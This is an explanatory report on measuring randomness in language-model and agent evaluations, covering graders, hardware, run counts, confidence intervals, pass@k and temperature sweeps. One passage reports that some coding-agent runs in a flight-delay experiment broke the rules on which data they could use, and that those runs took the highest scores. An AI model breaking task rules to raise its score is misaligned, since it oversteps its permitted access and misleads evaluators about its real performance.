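Evaluators should compare the exact text that reached the model before attributing differences to hardware. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Runs that continued past midnight therefore used a different prompt, and outputs diverged on up to 37.6% of problems that would otherwise have matched. The researchers fixed the date for all their reported experiments.

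### Tools and simulated users

In an agent test, the environment also adds variation. Live web search results differ from day to day as pages and rankings change. A code runner can affect the test result if a program finishes just within the time limit in one attempt but just exceeds it in another on a busier machine.

A private search index can also return different results for the same query. Suzuki rebuilt an index of the same documents in Elasticsearch, a widely used search program. With the program's default vector search, which looks for texts with similar meaning, 3 of 33 queries returned different results after the rebuild. Its keyword ranking stayed the same after the rebuild but changed when Suzuki added a document and then deleted it, because Elasticsearch keeps deleted documents for a while. An agent that creates and removes a file could therefore leave a slightly different environment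 for the next attempt. The usual precaution is to start every attempt from a fresh copy of the environment.

Some tests also have a simulated user, a second language model that plays, for example, a customer who was billed incorrectly. Its messages can vary for all the reasons described so far, and they become part of the agent's next prompt. If the simulated customer gives the order number in one attempt and leaves it out in another, the agent is no longer doing the same task in both.

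Conversations like these are hard to replay. The experiment with re-sent requests used τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated users. Of 56 regenerated model calls, 52 had already diverged from the original conversation. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, rerunning an attempt gives only about one call that an evaluator can fairly compare with the original.

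### Graders

A code grader adds no randomness itself, but it can turn harmless differences in wording into differences in score. Atil and colleagues give the example of "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer", which a strict grader may score differently.

Model graders sometimes give different verdicts on the same text. Suzuki studied a similar task, deciding whether a document satisfies a requirement, rather than grading itself. Within one day, ten of the 14 deployments changed their verdict on at least one prompt. The least stable, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Azure, changed its verdict on 18 of 70 prompts, and pairs of its runs disagreed on an average of 14% of prompts. Some of the prompts were hundreds of thousands of characters long, so a grader with a short answer and a clear rubric may well be more consistent.

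With reasoning turned down to the lowest setting, the number of unstable verdicts rose in seven of the eight deployments that allowed the change. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own interface, it rose from 14 to 42. The evidence that the models quoted was less stable than their verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23, so an evaluator who reads one explanation from a model grader should not assume that the next would cite the same facts.

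Changed verdicts usually affect the final score less than their number suggests, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a second grading of 100 answers turns six failures into successes and four successes into failures, ten verdicts have changed but the score has risen by only two points. Evaluators should therefore count changed verdicts as well as compare totals. Neither check will detect a mistake that a grader makes every time, and some graders consistently misgrade refusals.

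### Isolating each source

To separate these sources, the evaluator repeats one stage of the test and keeps everything before it fixed. This requires complete records. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends archiving raw outputs regardless, since a provider may change a hosted model without notice.

| What to repeat | What to keep fixed | Where any differences come from |
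|---|---|---|
| Grading | Saved answers or trajectories | The grader |
| Saved tool calls | The calls and the starting state of the environment | The tools and environment |
| The model's next reply | The whole saved conversation up to that point | Sampling and numerical computation |
| The same reply on another day, host or GPU | The conversation and all settings | Hardware, hosting or model version |

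Grading is a sensible place to start because testing it requires no new attempts. To test the tools, the evaluator sends the saved calls to a fresh copy of the environment and compares the results with the saved ones, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. The evaluator can test a simulated user in the same step by giving it the saved conversation and asking for its next message several times.

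To measure the randomness that comes from the model, the evaluator cuts a saved trajectory just before one of the model's replies and requests that reply many times. The prompt includes the saved tool results, so the live environment cannot affect the replies. If the evaluator can set the temperature, they do this at temperature 0 and then at the temperature used in the test. Variation at temperature 0 comes from the computation, and most of the additional variation at the test temperature probably comes from sampling. If the temperature cannot be set, the evaluator cannot separate the two sources. Replaying a whole attempt from saved tool results rarely works, because the model soon makes a call that has no saved result.

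Suzuki's document-checking system records a hash, a short code computed from the exact data, after every stage from reading the documents to writing the verdict. When two runs differ, the difference began at the first stage where the hashes don't match. After the change of GPU, for example, the hashes matched for ordinary text files but differed for the text from 10 of 43 scanned documents. This and other changes in the search stage altered 126 of 776 prompts before the model began to judge them.

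A few repeats on one prompt prove little. If a verdict changes with probability p each time, five repeats all agree with probability (1 − p)^5, which is still 5% when p is 45%. Suzuki therefore treats five identical outputs only as "no change observed". Repeats spread over many prompts are more informative. If none of 70 prompts changes its verdict over five runs, probably fewer than about 4% of similar prompts would.

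A source can vary without having much effect on the score. Suppose five runs of an agent test score between 58% and 66%. Re-grading one run five times gives 61% or 62% each time, so the grader contributes little. A third of the saved searches now return different pages, so the evaluator repeats the five runs with a frozen copy of the search index. The scores still range from 59% to 66%. The model found what it needed with either set of search results, and most of the variation must come from the model itself.

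### What repeatable outputs cost

Batch invariance directly fixes the batching problem, but only evaluators who run the model themselves can turn it on. The slowdown depends heavily on the software and the load. With a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman test, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 to 55 seconds to generate 1,000 short outputs, compared with 26 seconds normally. Suzuki's concurrent test took 18% longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model, describes the slowdown from the company's own batch-invariant method as negligible. On a shared server, batch invariance may also slow other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch through slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

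vLLM, a popular program for serving open-weight models, offers batch invariance through a single setting, but the feature is still in beta and its developers have verified it only on certain models and hardware. Suzuki also found a gap in it. When the server had a small limit on how much prompt text it processed at once and eight requests arrived together, more than 110 of 776 outputs differed from the reference run. An evaluator should test for identical outputs under realistic load before relying on the setting. For a test that runs as one offline job, vLLM suggests an alternative, which is to turn off multiprocessing so that the program always schedules the requests in the same way.

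Batch invariance does not make different types of GPU produce the same output. To achieve that, Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32, which takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. They also built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs differed between setups. Cooper and colleagues found that with LayerCast, up to 0.5% of problems still produced different text across their three GPU types. Their own version, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition in most of the model. With ReproFuse, the text differed for only one problem in one of twelve tests, and it ran 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

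Controlling the other sources of randomness also has drawbacks. A frozen copy of the web gives every attempt the same pages, but the test then measures search on that copy instead of the live web. A simulated user with a fixed script can't react to an unexpected question from the agent. Taking the majority verdict of three model graders makes grading more consistent but triples its cost.

Like repeated attempts from one seed, the 1,000 identical Feynman biographies give no more information about the model than a single one would. At some points the model still assigns almost equal probabilities to two continuations. The software now picks the same one every time, but it might pick the other on a different type of GPU.

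Temperature can affect the precision of a score. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, cites an example by the researcher Evan Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the variance of a true-or-false test from 1/12 to 1/4. These numbers fit a test where the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With one attempt per question, the variance per question is 1/4 at either temperature. At temperature 1, averaging more attempts lowers it towards 1/12, the part that comes from the choice of questions. At temperature 0, every attempt gives the same answer, so repeating the test leaves the variance at 1/4.

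If the server is batch-invariant, an evaluator can run each attempt at the temperature of interest with a different seed and record the seeds. Anyone with the same setup can then replay any attempt exactly, and the attempts together show how much the model's behaviour varies.

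## Choosing the number of runs and the statistic

Recording the seeds makes attempts repeatable, but the evaluator still has to decide how many attempts to make. Many published scores for agents are based on one attempt per task. That is enough to distinguish an agent that solves 20% of the tasks from one that solves 60%, but often not enough to distinguish 31% from 33%. To choose the number of attempts, the evaluator needs to know how much the score varies by chance alone.

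### Ten identical runs of a coding test

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. An agent edits a project's code, and automated tests check whether the issue is resolved. The researchers paired three open-weight models with two scaffolds. They ran each pair ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature the model's developer suggests, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

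Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. Nano-agent is the researchers' own minimal scaffold, and R2E-Gym is a fuller one that DeepSWE-preview was trained with. The table gives the average score over ten runs, plus or minus the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
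|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The largest gap came from Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature 0, which solved 60.6% of the tasks in one run and 66.6% in another. Someone who saw only those two runs might easily conclude that the second came from a better model.

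Temperature 0 did not remove the spread, since rounding and batching still change the output. The abstract reports standard deviations above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", which is true of three of the six configurations. The spread was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the suggested temperature in all six. This is only weak evidence that temperature 0 makes agents less consistent, because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

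Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two attempts at the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Even with greedy decoding, the attempts differed within the first 1% of the trajectory.

In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change Django, a framework for building websites, so that programs could loop directly over the pages of a long list. Two attempts at temperature 0 shared their first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first attempt, the model searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. The researchers picked this example, so it shows that a small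 early difference can change the outcome, but not how often that happens.

The table also shows that models can respond very differently to temperature. With nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. With R2E-Gym, its score was 15 points lower at temperature 0. Chance can't explain such gaps, because with ten runs at each temperature the random error in the difference is well under a point. The researchers attribute the gaps to exploration, meaning that random draws help the agent find solutions, but they did not test that explanation separately.

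Devstral-2's performance barely changed, but its suggested temperature is 0.2, so the researchers changed its setting far less than DeepSWE-preview's. Their results don't show how Devstral-2 would perform at temperature 1.

These figures all come from one benchmark and three open-weight models. Both scaffolds kept the whole conversation, so the figures don't cover agents that use compaction. They also don't apply to models with much higher scores. If attempts are independent, an agent that solves 95% of 500 tasks can't have a standard deviation between runs of more than about 1 percentage point, because few of the tasks have uncertain outcomes.

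Closed models vary between runs too. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents on web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had overall grades 0.001 apart, but each grade had a standard deviation of about 0.025 over three runs. Claude Fable 5 was much steadier, at 0.004. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and *EvoWeb* divided by the number of runs instead of that number minus one, which makes the estimate about 18% too small for three runs.

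### Random error from attempts and from tasks

The standard deviation between runs describes what happens when an agent repeats the same 500 tasks. Another 500 issues of the same kind would give a different score even if the agent behaved identically every time, because some sets happen to contain more easy issues than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. The variance of the score is then

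variance = B/n + W/(n × K)

where n is the number of tasks and K the number of attempts at each. B is the variance between tasks, which is large when the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. W is the average variance of a single attempt within a task. If the agent solves a task with probability p, that task contributes p(1 − p) to W, which is zero for a task it always or never solves and largest for one it solves half the time.

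DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% with R2E-Gym can serve as an example. With one pass-or-fail attempt per task, B and W together equal the score times one minus the score, or 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.1 points. (The standard error is the standard deviation that the score would have over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side.)

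The ten runs show how much of this comes from the attempts. Their standard deviation was 1.5 points, or 0.015, so W/500 is 0.015², and W is 0.1125. That leaves about 0.113 for B. More runs shrink only the part that contains W:

| Runs of 500 tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 points |
| 2 | 1.84 points |
| 5 | 1.65 points |
| 10 | 1.58 points |
| Unlimited | 1.50 points |

Nine extra runs reduce the standard error by a quarter, and no number of runs can bring it below 1.5 points. Adding 500 new tasks and running all 1,000 once would reduce it to 1.5. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) shows that this holds generally. For a fixed total number of attempts, the second term of the formula stays the same however the attempts are divided, so it is best to use as many tasks as possible and repeat them only when there are no more. In the paper's example,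 where B is five times as large as W and the total is 400 attempts, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of ten tasks. The calculation assumes that tasks are free, though, and writing a good new task often costs much more than rerunning an old one.

When the evaluator is interested only in the tasks in the test, the choice of tasks adds no error, and the standard error of the ten-run average is 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving theory test with public questions as an example of such a case. From the same ten runs, the evaluator can report both "34.4% on these 500 issues, give or take 1 point" and "34.4% on issues of this kind, give or take 3 points". A margin of error is hard to use if the report doesn't explain which of these it describes.

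A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 500 tasks as 5,000 independent results. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.67 points, less than half the correct 1.58. Miller warns against it because ten attempts at one task share that task's difficulty. The safe method is to average the attempts at each task, then compute the standard error from the 500 averages. Mustahsan and colleagues print the formula that treats every attempt as independent, but they can't have used it for their results. On one set of 53 questions with 64 attempts each, it would give a margin of 1.4 points, but they report 8.7.

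Task-level results also give the best estimate of W, which comes from averaging the variance within each question. The example above instead used the standard deviation of a few run totals. When Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions in which every answer was a coin flip, the estimate from run totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from task-level results. For DeepSWE-preview, ten run totals alone would give a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 2.7 points for the standard deviation.

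### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose that evaluators publish the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) alongside accuracy. Medical researchers use it to check whether a measurement gives the same result twice. Here it is the share of the variance of single attempts that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = B / (B + W)

In the DeepSWE-preview example, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.113/0.226, or 0.5. The ICC helps with planning because it shows how much repetition can help. Making K attempts at each task multiplies the standard error of a single run by √(ICC + (1 − ICC)/K). With four attempts, the standard error falls by 31% if the ICC is 0.30 but by only 9% if it is 0.77.

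The researchers, from the search company You.com, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search on two sets of questions. One was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require reasoning and tools, at three levels of difficulty. The other was a random sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which require information from several documents. They ran each question 64 times. The last column of the table is calculated from their reported between-task variance and ICC.

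| Test | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Attempt variance (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 |
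| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent, and conclude from Level 3 that GPT-5 is much more consistent than GPT-4o. But GPT-5's results on a typical Level 3 question varied about twice as much from one attempt to the next as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o varied little because it nearly always failed, and its ICC was low because its results also differed little between questions. The ICC depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the agent, so W is a better measure of how consistent an agent is.

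For the same reason, their rule that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises is too strict. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the higher accuracy but the lower ICC. Whether its 14-point lead is real depends on the standard error of the difference.

The ICC also takes many attempts to estimate. On Level 3, GPT-4o's estimate was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts on the easier levels and about 32 on Level 3. Comparing two agents may take more or fewer attempts than measuring the ICC. The variance between attempts may also include some inconsistency in the grader, a language model that the researchers did not check for stability.

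### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator runs two agents n times each, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of s between runs. Each agent's average score then has a standard error of s/√n, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). By convention, the evaluator accepts a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good agents would be that far apart in 5% of experiments.

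If the true difference d were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would fall short of the threshold half the time. For the experiment to succeed 80% of the time, d has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per agent:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

With s = 1.5 points and d = 2 points, n is 8.8, so the evaluator needs 9 runs of each agent. For a difference of 1 point, n is 35.3, which means 36 runs. Halving the difference always quadruples the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they had observed:

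| True difference | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The smallest run counts in the table are too low for most evaluators. An evaluator can't estimate s from a single run of each agent and would have to know it from earlier tests. Two or three runs give such a poor estimate that 1.96 is no longer the right threshold. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this assumption, and 11 of their 12 configurations passed, although ten runs are too few to reveal moderate departures from the curve.

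A team that tests agents on a single task of its own can need many more runs, because luck can't average out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They paired each agent with each of two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairs 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairs. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pair ahead 28–44% of the time. By the same approximation as above, telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs per agent.

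Few evaluators can afford that for every configuration. Running all 32 combinations of test, agent and method three times would have cost *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) about $7,500. The study instead repeated the eight baselines and nine of the other combinations, ran the remaining 15 once, and judged each single run by the spread of its baseline's repeated runs. This works only if the method under test leaves the spread unchanged, which is why the study repeated the nine. That assumption becomes doubtful when a method changes the score a lot, because the score of an agent that solves half of its tasks can vary more between runs than the score of one that solves a tenth.

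### Comparing models on the same tasks

The run formula applies when the evaluator wants to know whether one agent is better on the tasks in the test. If the result should also hold for similar tasks, B matters again, but running both agents on the same tasks removes much of it. A hard task lowers both agents' scores, so subtracting one score from the other on each task partly cancels the effect of difficulty.

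Suppose model A solves 50 of 100 tasks and model B solves 56. If B solves every task that A solves and six more, the difference of 6 points has a standard error of 2.4 points, and B is probably better. If B instead solves 30 tasks that A fails, but fails 24 that A solves, the standard error is 7.3 points, and the same lead is very weak evidence that B is better. The totals are identical in both cases, so readers need the task-level results to tell them apart.

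Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. He illustrates it with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads on two of three tests by about 3 points each, and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the third, which has 5,000 questions. After pairing, only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, even though a reader who counted wins would choose Dreadnought.

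Pairing and repetition work best together. The next table adds a second agent to the DeepSWE-preview example. This agent has the same score and variances as the first, and the two agents' chances of success have an assumed correlation of 0.8 across tasks.

| Standard error of the difference | 1 run each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each agent | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Same tasks, paired | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

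Once pairing has removed most of the error from the choice of tasks, most of the remaining error comes from the attempts, and extra runs can reduce it. Wang found this pattern across many tests and pairs of models. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for a statistically significant result without pairing or averaging, by 8 points with either one, and by 2 to 4 points with both. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two versions of a model that was still in training. The gap between them was 1.7 standard errors with pairing alone and 3.5 after also averaging the results of five successive training checkpoints.

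With 500 tasks, the paired standard error in the example would still be 0.95 points even after unlimited runs. A true difference must be 2.8 times that, or 2.7 points, for the evaluator to detect it 80% of the time. Nine runs are therefore enough to establish that one agent is 2 points better on these 500 tasks, but no number of runs can reliably establish the same difference for issues of this kind in general.

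Miller's formula combines both sources of error and gives the number of tasks:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / d²

V is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. W_A and W_B are the models' attempt variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per task. With V = 1/9 and no attempt variance, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 tasks. In another of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions and both attempt variances are 1/6. Going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to about 7.5. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.6.

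Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at low temperature, because the change can alter the score itself. In one of his examples with true-or-false questions, a model's average score rises from 67% at temperature 1 to 75% at temperature 0.

### Small sets and related tasks

The usual confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on an approximation that needs many tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that the intervals are too narrow. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. If a model solves 18 of 20 tasks, the usual interval runs from 77% to 103%. If it solves all 20, the interval has zero width, which wrongly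 implies that the model's true success rate is certain to be 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which standard statistics software provides. For x successes in n tasks, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 70% to 97% for 18 successes in 20 tasks and from 84% to 100% for 20 in 20. The formula assumes one attempt per task. Someone who enters 200 attempts at 20 tasks as if they were 200 tasks makes the pooling mistake of treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent.

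A large set of tasks may contain less information than its size suggests if groups of tasks come from the same source. For example, an agent that understands the structure of one software project will probably do well on several issues from it. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates. With 100 problems drawn from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time.

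The effect is milder on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 projects. For a typical agent, scores on a random sample of 40 tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 for a sample of 20 tasks from each of two projects. Qiu estimates that scores on the concentrated sample vary about as much as scores on 26 random tasks. A rough correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between tasks from the same source. With about 42 tasks per project and Qiu's typical ρ of 0.034, the factor is 2.4. DeepSWE-preview's one-run standard error would then rise from 2.1 points to about 3.3 for predicting its score on other projects. The true figure is probably higher because the projects also differ in size.

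Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which make this correction using the test's own results. On one reading test with several questions per passage, they were three times as large as the usual standard errors. But they need a fair number of sources. When all 40 tasks came from a single project, a related method that resamples whole projects never produced an interval that contained the true score, since one project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu got much better intervals by estimating ρ from the public results of ten earlier agents.

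Repeated runs also leave the prompt wording fixed. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of a score into parts due to the task, the wording and the attempt. An evaluator who sends the same prompt ten times measures only the variance between attempts, and would have to reword the prompt to learn whether the score depends on its phrasing.

### Success once, at least once or every time

An average over attempts estimates pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Two other statistics describe what happens over several attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of m attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

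pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks.

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, there are 45 ways to choose two attempts. Both fail in 21 of them, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Both succeed in 3 of them, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. Putting the observed success rate of 30% into the probability formulas instead gives 1 − 0.7² = 51% for pass@2 and 0.3² = 9% for pass^2. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k, and it overestimates pass^k for the same reason.

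Applying the shortcut to the average over all tasks is far worse. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If every task had that same chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues found 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent can solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with 63.5% for pass@1, 76.2% for pass@5 and 49.1% for pass^5. (Their introduction describes a maximum gap of 24.9 points as the distance between best-case and worst-case performance. According to their results, it is the distance from pass@1 to pass@5, and the full distance from pass^5 to pass@5 is larger.)

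The right statistic depends on what happens after a failure. pass@1 suits a user who asks once and acts on the answer. pass^k suits a help desk that gets the same kind of request every day and should answer every customer correctly. pass@k suits someone who can try again until an attempt works, such as an attacker looking for one way into a network, or a programmer with automated tests that show which of five attempts is correct. Without such a check, the user can't tell which attempt is correct, and pass@k overstates how useful the agent is to them.

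The check also has to catch cheating. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that 10 of 312 runs had broken the rules about which data the agents could use, and those 10 included the seven highest scores. Keeping the best attempt without this check would favour runs that broke the rules. When the researchers rejected such runs first, the best of three attempts was reliably better than a single attempt, although three attempts were far too few to rank the agents.

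The same formulas apply in a safety test, with harmful conduct counted in place of success, so pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does harm. If an agent leaks private data in 1% of attempts at some task, the chance of at least one leak in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A rate that looks small in a table of averages can make harm nearly certain when a company runs the agent thousands of times a day.

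### When nothing bad happens in the test

Many safety tests end with no harmful attempts at all, and the usual standard error is then zero. The evaluator can still calculate how high the true rate might be. If each attempt does harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

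(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If no harm occurs in 100 attempts, the upper bound on its rate is about 3%, and if none occurs in 1,000, the bound is about 0.3%. (A 95% Wilson interval gives 3.7% for 100 attempts, partly because it allows for error on both sides.) To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts with no harm.

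A model with no cases in 100 attempts is therefore not clearly safer than one with two, since its true rate could also be 2%. The bound also applies only to the temperature, tools and safeguards used in the test.

The number of different prompts also matters, because a model may behave badly on a few kinds of prompt and never on the rest. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 30 prompts and sees no harm. The average rate of harm on those 30 prompts is probably below 3/300, or 1%. But if 5% of all similar prompts triggered the harm every time, a random set of 30 would still miss all of them with a probability of 0.95^30, or 21%. The upper bound on the share of such prompts is about 3/30, or 10%, and more attempts at the same 30 prompts won't lower it. One attempt at each of 300 different prompts would lower it to 1% with the same total number of attempts.

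## Varying temperature

Running more attempts at one temperature makes the score at that temperature more precise, but doesn't show how the model would score at another. To find out, an evaluator can run a temperature sweep, which gives the model the same tasks at several temperatures and changes nothing else. This works only on models that still accept a temperature setting.

### Running a temperature sweep

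The sweep should include the temperature the product uses. Temperature 0 is also useful, because many published scores come from it. A temperature somewhat above the product's shows how close the product is to the point where the model's output breaks down. For a product that runs at 0.7, the evaluator might choose 0, 0.7, 1 and 1.2.

Top-p and top-k should stay at the product's values throughout, because the effect of temperature depends heavily on them. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which proposes a new cut-off, gives an extreme example. With top-p, Llama 3 70B solved 74% of a set of algebra problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 10. With the new cut-off, it still solved 74% at temperature 10.

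Nobody deploys a model at temperature 10, but cut-offs can matter at much lower values. When Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, ran Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p of 0.9, a detector flagged 70.5% of its responses as garbled at temperature 1.5 and nearly all at temperature 2. They switched to another cut-off, p-less sampling, which kept the text coherent. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a small reasoning model, which lost a lot of accuracy with most other cut-offs as the temperature rose to 2 but generally did not with p-less sampling. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), cut-offs may also be why one of the two models in the government institutes' joint exercise responded less to temperature.

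The evaluator should run the same number of attempts per task at each temperature, with a new seed for each attempt, and alternate between temperatures. If all the attempts at temperature 0 run on Monday and all those at temperature 1 run on Tuesday, a change the provider made overnight would look like an effect of temperature.

The last step is to compare the results task by task. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of how well models recall obscure knowledge, is a good example. It ran four open-weight models on 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, with the same prompts, reasoning settings, output limit, cut-offs and grader. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and none of the changes was significant in a paired test.

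That test, called McNemar's test, uses only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose a model solves 40 of 500 tasks only at temperature 0 and 30 others only at temperature 1, so its score is 2 points lower at temperature 1. If temperature made no difference, each of these 70 tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction. The gap between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √70, or about 8.4, so a gap of 10 could easily be chance. With several attempts per task, the evaluator can compare the two temperatures using the same paired analysis as for two models.

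Without such a check, noise can easily be mistaken for an effect of temperature. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on mathematics problems peaks at moderate temperatures, and suggests that some randomness helps the model explore. Out of 156 answers, 49 were correct at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1. The peak is therefore one correct answer more than at temperature 0, and the drop from 50 to 46 is about half a standard error if the answers are independent.

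### One attempt or many

The best temperature when a model gets one attempt at a question may not be the best when it gets many. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the chance of solving a question changes with temperature. They gave four open-weight models programming, mathematics and social-reasoning questions, and typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

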